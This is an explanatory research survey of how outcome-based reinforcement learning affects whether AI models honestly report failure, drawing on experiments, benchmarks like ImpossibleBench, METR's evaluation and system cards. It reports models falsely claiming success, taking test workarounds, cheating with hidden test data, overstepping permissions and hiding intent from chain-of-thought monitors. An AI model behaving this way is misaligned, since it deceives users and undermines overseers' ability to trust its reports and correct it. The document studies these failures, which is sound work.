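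A majority vote of the best three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because the judges tended to misjudge the same runs. Stronger judges are also expensive. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts at each, needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. The cost pushes developers towards cheaper judges, which were usually more lenient in these tests.

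Sun and colleagues trained a small model, OS-Shepherd-9B, to be a stricter judge. They fine-tuned it on about 97,000 judgements on which strong judges had agreed, then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 cases, most of them failures that looked like successes. On the hard set, it caught 57.6% of failures, up from 14.1%, but it also rejected 33.7% of real successes, up from 2.3%. An agent trained with this judge would get less reward for both false claims and real work.

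The researchers consider false successes the more harmful error because training then directly reinforces the wrong behaviour. They infer this from how training works; their experiments measured the judges' accuracy, not the honesty of agents trained with them.

Even a perfect judge would not reward an honest report of failure. Sun and colleagues instruct judges to fail any run that is persistently blocked by an outside obstacle, such as a login page or a network fault, "even if the agent behaved logically". This is a reasonable way to measure whether a task is complete, but it means the exchange-rate agent that correctly reports the missing connection still scores 0.

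### Why training cannot reinforce a report the model no longer writes

Training can't reinforce honest reports once the model stops writing them, just as it can't reinforce workarounds the model never tries. If 20% of failed runs end in an honest report, a group with five failures has a 67% chance of containing at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is 5%. Each of Feng and colleagues' main training runs produced 9,600 responses. If honest reports had fallen to one in 100,000 failures, the chance of even one appearing in the whole run would be about 9%, even if every response failed.

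Success claims are much less likely to disappear than honest failure reports, because a success claim is accurate whenever the model succeeds. Honest failure reports depend on failures, which become rarer as the model improves. A model that passes 90% of the time has, on average, less than one failure in a group of eight runs. If honest reports drift close to zero, the drift is hard to reverse because training seldom samples the reports that could reverse it.

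In an experiment with programming tasks, Feng and colleagues found that once the model had stopped producing failure reports, rewarding reports that matched the real test results did not bring them back. In a small experiment on their arithmetic puzzle, where the model could still produce reports, a direct reward could restore them. They also combined a direct reward with reference anchoring, which penalises the model for drifting from its behaviour before reinforcement learning. The penalty could keep reports in the samples, but the combination did not reliably keep them accurate when the researchers deliberately corrupted the reward so that it depended on a claimed pass.

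A model may stop admitting failure without losing the ability to do so. Feng and colleagues gave two larger models that rarely admitted failure the opening words of an admission, at the point where a report could begin. The models went on to acknowledge the failure in 97% and 100% of cases. Only two models were tested, but the result suggests that training had made the opening words rare and left the ability to write the rest of the report largely intact. A reward for honest reports can only reinforce reports that the model writes, so it has to start while the model still writes those opening words, or something else has to prompt them first.

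## What happens to failure reports when models are trained on success alone?

Training on success alone makes failure reports unpredictable and, in some settings, rarer. The most direct evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who taught a small model to admit failure and then trained twenty copies of it, rewarding only correct answers. The twenty models solved puzzles about equally well, but one admitted 90% of its failures and another only 26%.

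### Twenty models trained the same way

The researchers wanted to know whether a model's habit of admitting failure survives this training, so they first had to teach a model that habit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model with about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 1,000 examples of the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. Of these, 865 reached the target. The other 135 used puzzles altered so that the target was out of reach. A model searched for a solution to these puzzles, and the researchers stopped it after at least eight attempts. They then kept a near miss and added a short ending that accurately reported the failure.

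The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning for 300 steps. At each step the model answered four puzzles eight times each, and an exact checker determined the reward. The reward did not depend on the failure reports, and there was no penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour. The researchers repeated this procedure twenty times, changing only the puzzle order and the random draws used to generate answers.

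They then gave each trained model the same 20 puzzles, 24 times each. The starting model had failed these puzzles and admitted it. This selection yields plenty of failures to study but could distort the result, so the researchers later checked 80 puzzles they had not selected this way.

The starting model admitted 67.7% of its failures on the test puzzles. After reinforcement learning, the twenty models admitted 62.8% on average. The standard deviation between models was 18.5 percentage points, so the standard error of the average was about 4 points. Chance alone could easily produce a drop of this size. The average had also risen to 70.8% at step 60 before it fell.

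The differences between models were much larger than the change in the average. Disclosure rates ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, while the share of puzzles solved ranged only from 34.0% to 49.0%. The standard deviation of disclosure rates was 3.9 times that of solve rates. The correlation between the two was −0.03, so how many puzzles a model solved did not help predict how often it reported its failures.

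Half of the models trained with an exact grader admitted failure more often after training than before. This doesn't fit the simple account of outcome rewards, in which a model stops admitting failure because it earns nothing for doing so, but it roughly fits the previous section's argument about drift.

A developer who trains a model once gets one of these twenty outcomes. If the developer measures only the share of puzzles solved, the good and bad outcomes look almost the same.

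According to a separate classifier, an average of 69% of the models' failed answers ended by admitting the failure, 18% by falsely claiming success and 14% silently. False success claims ranged from 9% to 28% across the twenty models, and silent endings from 0% to 51%. Feng and colleagues give no matching figures for the starting model, so these numbers don't show whether training made false claims more common.

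Some of the variation between models comes from wording, because the main detector misses admissions that don't use its set phrases. With the broadest detectors, the standard deviation between the models fell from 0.185 to 0.113. On a full set of 100 test puzzles, disclosure rates ranged from 13% to 93% with the main detector and from 39% to 93% with the broadest, so the models still differed widely. On the 80 puzzles that the researchers had not selected based on the starting model's admissions, rates with the main detector ranged from 12% to 88%, so the selection did not cause the spread.

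The main detector reads the model's written reasoning, but outcome rewards also constrain the quality of that text only loosely. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle and found that on 19 of them its answers came to depend less on the reasoning it wrote. An admission in the reasoning may therefore be accurate but does not reliably show how the model reached its answer.

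### Larger models, other puzzles and longer training

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, including OLMo-2-1B, another small open model. They also added a shortest-path task, which requires finding the shortest route through a small grid with blocked cells. A valid but longer route counts as a failure. Their second training method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that doesn't compare attempts within a group.

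| Model and task | Models trained | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 46–61% | 0–99% |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 15–56% | 0–77% |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown, told to report failure | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown, PPO | 8 | 23–26% | 67–81% |

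On the shortest-path task, the starting model admitted 9 of its 75 failures, or 12%. Although the reward never depended on admissions, some of the models trained from the starting model stopped admitting failure altogether, and at least one admitted nearly every failure. Outcome training can evidently make a model either more or less likely to admit failure.

The results for the 7B models fit the simple account better. On average, these models admitted 32% of their failures by the main detector and 52% by a broader one. Copies that the researchers kept close to their starting behaviour with the penalty described below admitted 80% and 84%, respectively. Outcome-only training therefore seems to have removed much of the habit of admitting failure at this size. False success claims made up 27% of failed answers on average, ranging from 2% to 59% across individual models. But the 7B models differed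 much more in skill than the 1.5B models did, which makes this comparison less clean.

Reinforcement learning also made failure reports unstable when they came from an instruction. This matters because a habit trained with only 135 artificial examples might be fragile anyway. In the 32B experiment, the researchers did no fine-tuning on failure reports and simply told the model in the prompt to report failure. Before reinforcement learning, the model admitted about 64% of its failures. Afterwards, the rates across eight training runs ranged from 6% to 63% by the main detector, or from 17% to 100% after a correction based on blind reading of the answers.

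Before any outcome-only reinforcement learning by Feng and colleagues, the same model admitted none of its failures on this puzzle when the prompt didn't ask for reports. If an experiment starts with a model like this and there are few admissions at the end, the last stage of training can't be assumed to be the cause.

The wide spread did not appear in every experiment. Under PPO the eight models stayed within 14 percentage points of each other, but they also solved fewer puzzles, so the smaller spread may reflect less learning rather than a better method. A version of Qwen 1.5B trained to imitate a reasoning model varied little across three training runs. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, kept admitting failure at a uniformly high rate. Three runs with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, also did not vary widely. With so few runs per model, these checks suggest that some models may resist the drift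 but don't explain why.

Three hundred steps is a short training run, and the few results from longer runs are worrying. Feng and colleagues continued three of the 1.5B models to step 600, where the main detector found disclosure rates of 4%, 0% and 0%, and the broadest detector found 10%, 16% and 22%. Disclosure rates among five 7B models still ranged from 0% to 92% at step 600, and three OLMo 7B models finished 1,200 steps at 87%, 0% and 56%.

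In one long run with the imitation-trained Qwen model, the main detector's reading fell to 7% because the model had changed its phrasing, while broader detectors still found admissions in 88% to 91% of failures. Results from the three 1.5B models are consistent with the habit of admitting failure fading at different speeds in different runs and eventually vanishing in most of them. The 7B and OLMo results are consistent with models settling at different admission rates. There are too few runs to decide between these explanations, and a developer who trains for much longer than 300 steps would want to know whether the rate would stay at 63% or keep falling.

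### Small differences that grow

A new random seed changes both the order of the puzzles and the random draws. To narrow down the cause, Feng and colleagues fixed the seed and changed only how the computer split each batch of 32 answers for processing. The split would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the order in which they add numbers changes the rounding.

Six ways of splitting the batch produced disclosure rates from 18.6% to 84.8%, with solve rates from 32.7% to 46.3%. When the researchers repeated one arrangement exactly, they got identical results all five times, so the differences came from the arrangement and not from hidden randomness. Switching to another type of GPU lowered the disclosure rate from 78.7% to 20.4%, at a similar solve rate.

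This should worry anyone who compares training recipes by running each one once. If one recipe ends at 80% and another at 20%, the difference could be due to rounding.

The researchers also tested whether a model's reporting habit is settled early in training. They saved the complete state of a training run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the later random draws. The ten continuations ended with disclosure rates between 11% and 88%. This was the widest range in eight such tests, four of which tracked a neutral codeword instead of an admission, and the median standard deviation within a test was 0.10. Among the twenty original models, the ranking at step 150 only weakly predicted the ranking at step 300 (a rank correlation of 0.14). A developer who checks for honest reports halfway through training and finds many can't assume they will persist to the end.

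Such small disturbances affect reporting much more than skill, partly because the reward corrects errors in skill. If a rounding difference makes the model slightly worse at arithmetic, the model fails more often, and training reverses the change. Training does not correct the same difference when it makes the model slightly less likely to begin a failure report.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the point in an answer where the models start to differ. Nearly all of them reached a place where a failure report could begin (median probability 95%), but they differed in whether they wrote one. The researchers cut failed answers off at this place and restarted them in several ways.

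Restarting without adding anything raised the average admission rate from 71% to 76%. Adding the blank line that had introduced failure reports in the fine-tuning examples raised it to 83% and cut the standard deviation between models from 0.156 to 0.069. Also telling the model that the checker had found its answer wrong had no consistent additional effect, but adding the first two words of a report raised admissions by 14 points over the blank line alone.

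This evidence suggests that the models that stopped reporting failures had mostly lost the step that begins a report, and telling them they had failed did little to restore it. The result doesn't show whether a silent model had noticed its own error, since an inserted verdict may not work like the model's own recognition. The blank line that began these reports was also a quirk of the fine-tuning examples. Without this fine-tuning, the models wrote it at this point less than once in a thousand times, and the larger models begin their reports differently.

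### Blame on the reporting words explains little of it

As the previous section noted, the words of an honest report received blame in all 517 of the mixed groups that Feng and colleagues examined. To test whether the blame matters, they trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the words of the report were shielded from it.

In a pilot with three pairs, the shield raised disclosure in every pair, by 0.19 on average. The 95% confidence interval, 0.02 to 0.37, only just excluded zero. In three larger tests, shielding changed disclosure by +0.052 in 15 Countdown pairs, by +0.045 in another 20 Countdown pairs and by −0.006 in 20 shortest-path pairs. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The interval for the 20 Countdown pairs, −0.058 to +0.149, is consistent with a modest effect but not with one as large as the pilot's average.

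The shield did not reliably make the models more alike either. When the researchers removed the negative credit for failure altogether, the models varied just as widely, and the share of puzzles they solved was about 6 percentage points lower, presumably because they could no longer learn as much from their mistakes.

These results fit the previous section's argument that blame on the reporting words largely cancels out. Such blame may lower disclosure a little in some runs, but it does not explain why one model reports 90% of its failures and its counterpart reports 26%.

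### Reference anchoring and its price

Reference anchoring, the penalty for drift introduced in the previous section, might preserve a habit that the reward doesn't. Feng and colleagues applied it only to wrong answers in a valid format, so a correct answer carried no penalty however much the model had changed.

For each token in a failed answer, the penalty is proportional to

e^r − r − 1, where r = ln(p_start / p_now)

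Here p_start is the probability the starting model gave the token, and p_now is the probability the current model gives it. If the two are equal, r and the penalty are both 0. Suppose that at the end of a failed attempt, the starting model would skip the report 30% of the time and the current model 80% of the time. Then r is about −0.98, and the first token of an ending without a report has a penalty of about 0.36, which is multiplied by a strength that the researchers set at 0.04.

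The anchor also penalises whatever the model writes in place of a failure report, so, unlike a reward for honest reports, it can in principle act on a batch of answers that contains no reports.

The researchers compared models trained with and without the anchor, using matched seeds.

| Setting | Pairs | Standard deviation of disclosure, no anchor | With anchor | Change in puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
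| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.19 | 0.09 | −6.0 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0.35 | about 0.10 | −8.3 points |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.28 | 0.09 | +6.9 points |

The anchor made the models much more alike in all three settings. For the 1.5B model on Countdown, part of this was due to slower learning. Unanchored models had a standard deviation of 0.14 at step 150, when their solve rate was about the same as that of the anchored models, so roughly half of the improvement remains after accounting for slower learning.

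Consistency does not guarantee honesty, however. In the 1.5B Countdown models, average disclosure went from 63% to 68%, a change too small to be sure of, and false success claims stayed at 18% of failed answers. But in the 7B models, false claims fell from 27% to 14% of failed answers, and silent endings fell from 21% to 2%. The anchor pulls a model back towards its starting point, so it helps most when the starting point was good and training had moved the model far from it. On shortest path, the starting model admitted only 12% of its failures, so even a perfect anchor would only preserve that low rate.

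It is hard to anchor the model without reducing the number of puzzles it solves, because honest reporting seems to depend on the same reasoning that training has to change for the model to solve more puzzles. Feng and colleagues tried anchoring only the text after the last attempt and, separately, only the 16 tokens around the point where a report could begin. Neither made reporting detectably more consistent, although both covered so little text that the penalty may have been too weak. Anchoring only the failed reasoning worked as well as anchoring the whole failed answer, and it reduced the share of puzzles solved by about as much, 6.4 points. More than 90% of the measured drift also occurred before the reporting point.

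Anchoring every answer, including correct ones, did not make the models detectably more consistent, and it led to a loss of 8.4 points. The 7B model solved more puzzles, but this was one model on one task, and Feng and colleagues don't take it as a sign that the loss disappears in larger models.

An anchor is best applied from the start of training. The researchers took ten models trained with an anchor for 150 steps and continued training each one several times, with the anchor on or off. Keeping it on halved the variation between continuations, from 0.138 to 0.065, but lowered the solve rate by about 4 points. When they added the anchor only halfway through training, the variation fell on average, but the fall was not statistically established.

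Anchoring could also damage the reasoning that overseers rely on. Feng and colleagues cite a finding from June 2026 that anchoring penalties can make models' written reasoning less faithful when the models exploit weaknesses in the graders of coding tasks. This may be because the starting model seldom wrote about tricking a grader, so a model that writes out such a plan departs further from its starting behaviour, and is penalised more, than one that carries out the trick without mentioning it. Anchoring meant to preserve honest reports could then teach a model not to mention its workarounds.

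Penalizing only failed answers should be less prone to this, since a workaround that passes counts as a success. For the same reason, it gives the model no incentive to be honest about the workaround. The Countdown and shortest-path tasks had exact checkers that left little to exploit, so the experiments on them could not have revealed the problem.

### Refusals on problems that have no answer

Feng and colleagues' models could report failure and still submit an answer. In Shi and colleagues' study, admitting failure meant not giving an answer, and the effect of training was much more one-sided. As the section on persistence described, all four of their models refused unanswerable maths problems less often after ordinary outcome training. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

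Outcome-based training probably affects refusals and admissions of failure in Countdown differently in large part because a refusal gives up any chance of reward from a lucky guess, while an admission in Countdown usually loses no reward. Training consistently discourages admissions that forfeit reward, but lets the frequency of other admissions drift.

Shi and colleagues then tested a remedy: rewarding refusal on some of the training problems. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition vague. A question about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became a question about subsets of "some positive integers". Only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on these problems, while ordinary problems required the correct answer.

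They replaced 10% of the training problems in this way and compared the results with ordinary training. The table shows refusals on their own test set of 246 unanswerable problems and accuracy on two sets of ordinary problems, one at school level (GSM8K) and one from a 2023 competition (AMC).

| Model | Refused, ordinary training | Refused, with 10% unanswerable | School maths | Competition maths |
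|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models learned to refuse. The smallest learned almost nothing from the 10% mixture, and its refusals rose to about 90% only with the 30% mixture. The 1% mixture had a small effect on every model.

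The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as minimal. That is fair for most of the comparisons, where accuracy fell by 5 points or fewer, but less so for the competition problems, where the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points. The size of these losses is uncertain because the competition set has only 40 problems, which the researchers ran eight times each. The loss was clear at 50% unanswerable problems, where Llama's average accuracy across the answerable tests fell from about 36% to 25%.

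Training on unanswerable maths also made the models refuse unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of them, up from 1%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. The results on ordinary maths problems rule out blanket refusal in maths, but nobody checked whether the models still answered factual questions they could have got right.

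The rewritten problems were also imperfect. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and judged about 87% to be good, though they often disagreed before discussing them. When rewritten problems make up 10% of the training data, a little over 1% of the data may therefore reward "I don't know" on a question that is answerable or obviously broken.

Another limit of this reward is that "I don't know" still scores 0 on a solvable problem that is too hard for the model, the same as a wrong answer. The training teaches a model to spot faulty questions, which is useful for an agent whose tools are broken, but gives it no reason to admit failure on a task that someone else could have completed. Most failed tasks are of that kind. A later section covers OpenAI's use of a similar idea with infeasible tasks for agents.

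### Human approval as the reward

In all of these experiments an automatic rule decided the reward, and a persuasive answer earned nothing extra. Many chatbots are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects whether people approve of an answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this teaches models to convince people that wrong answers are right.

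Wen and colleagues trained models on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then asked people to judge the answers within roughly 3 to 10 minutes. The training made the models better at convincing the judges, but not at the tasks themselves. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (April 2026), however, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the original paper's code. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, and may account for a significant portion of the results. They fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim.

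The critique is narrower than its title may suggest. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the experiments, and they explicitly accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The previous section's arithmetic of false passes also supports that claim. But the critique removes much of the reason to trust the size of the effect that Wen and colleagues measured, so their percentages should not be used to estimate how much ordinary training on approval increases false claims.

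## What have developers and evaluators reported about reasoning models?

The experiments in the previous section used small models and exact checkers. Commercial reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, work on messier tasks, and only their developers can rerun the training. Most reports on them therefore give rates, such as how often a model misstated its work on a set of tasks, with at most a guess about the cause.

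In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research group, reported on more than 1,000 conversations with a pre-release version of o3. In 71 transcripts the model claimed to run code on a laptop, which it did not have. Transluce was looking for false claims, so the count doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would have seen one.

The model gave false accounts of how it had worked, which an outcome reward doesn't check. Transluce suggested outcome-based training as a possible explanation but did not test it.

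### Coding tasks with no honest solution

Six months later, Zhong and colleagues published ImpossibleBench, the set of altered coding tests that only a workaround can pass. For example, if a function should return 4 for a certain input, they either changed the expected value to 5 or kept the original test and added another that required 5. A language model wrote the alterations. For the bug-fixing tasks, they then checked that neither the known fix nor an empty change could pass, and dropped 8.8% of the changed tests and 3.4% of the contradictory ones.

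GPT-5 passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks that had one changed value, but only 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way. The agent had tools and many files to work on in the bug-fixing tasks, but no tools in the short problems. Models that did better on the unaltered tasks also tended to pass more of the altered ones, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 used fewer workarounds than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

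The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models took workarounds. The researchers wrote four versions for the short problems, all of which told the agent not to modify the tests. The loosest asked it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. GPT-5 and o3 both took workarounds more than 85% of the time with the two loosest versions, but with the strictest, GPT-5 did so 1% of the time and o3 33%. The four versions made no significant difference to performance on the original problems. The effect was smaller on the bug-fixing tasks, where GPT-5 took workarounds 54% of the time under strict wording and 66% under looser wording.

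Because only the prompt changed, the comparison shows that the prompt's wording caused the difference in behavior. It doesn't explain why GPT-5 stopped only when told that stopping was acceptable.

ImpossibleBench counts how often agents pass tests altered to contradict the task specification, so a low score doesn't imply a high disclosure rate. An agent that fails an altered test and falsely claims success gets the same score as one that explains the contradiction, while an agent that uses a workaround to pass and openly describes it counts as cheating.

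The researchers also asked language models to find the workarounds in the transcripts. These monitors caught 86–89% of them on the short problems but only 42–65% on the bug-fixing tasks. The lower the detection rate, the larger the penalty needed to deter workarounds during training. If a workaround always passes unless the monitor catches it, a penalty of about 0.16 times the reward for success is enough at a detection rate of 86%, but at 42% the penalty has to be about 1.4 times the reward.

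Anthropic has used impossible coding problems in pre-release testing. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this 2026 model used workarounds less often than any of its predecessors.

| Model | No special prompt | Prompt against workarounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

All four figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with 40 attempts for each. If that is the sample size, the gap between the models without the prompt is only three attempts, which could easily be chance. The gap with the prompt is more convincing. Mythos Preview also scored 10 out of 10 for honesty under at least one prompting condition in a separate set of coding sessions. A model can evidently get full marks for honesty on one test and take a workaround in a fifth of attempts on another,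 so what "honesty" means in a system card depends on the tasks used to measure it.

### How METR scored cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can use workarounds often enough to make a measurement of its skill unreliable. In June, METR (2026), which tests advanced models independently of their developers, set out to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the evaluation used over 100 coding tasks, ranging in length from a few minutes to an entire day.

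METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. As a result, METR's estimate depended on how it treated the cheating runs.

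| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

Suppose, for example, that the model attempts eight long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 38% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those runs are left out, and 75% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below 50%, so the estimated horizon may be shorter than these tasks or far longer, depending on how the cheating is counted. The two larger estimates in METR's table are also well beyond the length of the longest tasks in the suite, so they rely on extrapolation.

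Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

In training, a grader that checks only the final result would score these cheating runs as successes. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours suggests that such a grader would have rewarded GPT-5.6 Sol for many long tasks it had not properly solved. However, METR measured the finished model and has not shown that false passes in training caused the cheating. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of its tasks can influence the rate of cheating, which agrees with Zhong and colleagues' findings.

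METR mostly measured capability, but it also concluded, from its own observations and from incidents that OpenAI disclosed to it, that the model had some overt undesirable tendencies, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. It found this partly reassuring because the behaviour was easy to see and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. OpenAI had also avoided training against the chain of thought, because such training would put pressure on a model to hide its intentions there. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR would worry that training had taught it to escape detection.

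One weakness of the argument is that evaluators can catch many overt cases and still miss an unknown number of quiet ones. METR accepts that outsiders can't settle the matter with pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's systems. It also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

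### Fewer false claims in chat, more overreach in coding

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave separate results for chat and for coding, and they point in opposite directions.

To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in chat, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. An automatic judge then labelled any misbehaviour in the replies by type. From this "deployment simulation", OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty 10% less often.

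OpenAI counted a change as significant if its test gave a probability below 0.1, without correcting for the number of categories it tested. Ten such tests on categories where nothing had changed would produce at least one false alarm about 65% of the time. When OpenAI compared a GPT-5.5 simulation with real GPT-5.5 traffic, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, an error as large as the improvement it forecast. Comparing one simulation with another removes errors that the two share, so the forecast 30% improvement is better evidence than that error suggests, but a single comparison is still weak evidence.

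For coding, OpenAI simulated the work of its own staff by having GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue the opening part of past sessions, while another model imitated the tools' responses. To check how realistic the continuations were, it showed a judge a simulated session and the original and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

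A monitor then graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use, so the effect is probably not an artifact of the simulation.

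The two results are compatible because they concern different behaviour. The chat result concerns false claims of success in the final message, while the coding result is an increase in serious overreach, at level 3. OpenAI describes overclaimed success as usually a low-severity problem, so the coding increase isn't evidence that false success claims became more common. Together, the results fit the earlier argument that outcome rewards favour persistence and workarounds more clearly than they favour lying in the final message, but they also fit several other explanations, including extra training on honest chat replies.

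In one example from the internal traffic, according to the monitor's summary, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew it had not done this. When someone challenged the claim, the model checked again and found that the script had set the result equal to the known target instead of computing it from the integral.

A checker that compared the script's output with the target would have passed this run. Most false claims could be honest mistakes, but here the monitor could read the model's reasoning and judged that the model knew the claim was false, though this was an automatic monitor's judgement of one case. The model readily made the admission when asked, much as Feng and colleagues' larger models acknowledged failure when the researchers supplied the opening words.

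OpenAI suspects that the rise in overreach comes partly from greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely. It has also found that the effects can be stronger when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) stresses persistence. This supports the idea that persistence leads to overreach, but it does not show whether outcome rewards made the model persistent.

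Persistence could also raise the rate of unwanted actions per session without any change in the model's inclinations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) says that persistence gives a model trained for very long tasks more opportunities to take unwanted actions. As an invented example, if a model takes an unacceptable step once in 10,000 steps, about 0.5% of 50-step sessions would contain at least one such step, compared with about 9.5% of 1,000-step sessions. A report that gives rates per session would show a nineteenfold increase from length alone.

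OpenAI paused internal access to that long-running model after it failed during long tasks in ways that existing tests had not covered. The company turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. The episode is a reason to distrust any single pre-release score.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from the same month, reports no new concerning alignment properties. This is a broad comparison with earlier Claude models and doesn't measure how often the model overclaims.

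### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of a good score

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly every test of this kind. Two of the tests examine the model's final message. In one, the model gets coding tasks chosen to tempt it into misleading statements, such as claiming actions it didn't complete or checks it never ran. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. In the other, the model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol's final message failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra's.

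Of the tests in these reports, the broken search tool test comes closest to measuring the disclosure rate, because the obstacle is real and the model is scored on whether it honestly mentions the problem. The test doesn't distinguish a model that leaves out the failure from one that falsely claims to have searched, and it also fails a model that answers correctly from memory without mentioning the tool. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such deception, so the results describe the model's own tendencies and overstate what users would see.

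Three more tests measure what the model does when something blocks the task. In the first row of the table, a second model denies it permission for an action. In the second row, the environment returns a warning such as an access error. In the third row, the model attempts extremely hard security exercises with a tempting route to the answer outside the assigned target.

| Behaviour, at the highest reasoning setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
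|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal of permission | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the off-limits route in a security exercise | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the refusal and warning tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have practised on them. The security test followed an incident earlier in the year in which OpenAI's agents, working on similar exercises, attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI did not build training tasks to match the security test, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they arose in other training tasks, and it presents the result as evidence that this training generalised. Astra solved only 1.3% of the security exercises legitimately, so nearly all of its runs failed without the shortcut. The score covers only what the model attacked, so an agent could respect the boundary,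 score well and still misreport its result.

OpenAI repeated the coding simulation on 54,218 tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). If the two models were equally prone to serious overreach, and the flags were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand comparisons.

The milder flags are more relevant to false success claims, since OpenAI places most overclaiming at the lower levels. Flags at level 1 or 2 appeared in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The categories that declined included deception, concealed uncertainty and exploiting the grader. Serious overreach is very rare, but the monitor flagged about one in seven tasks even for the better model.

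There is reason to discount these gains a little. The simulation's monitor judges a model by its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. A model that overclaims as often as before but reasons about it less openly would therefore receive fewer flags. The coding-deception and broken-search tests avoid this problem because they evaluate the final message.

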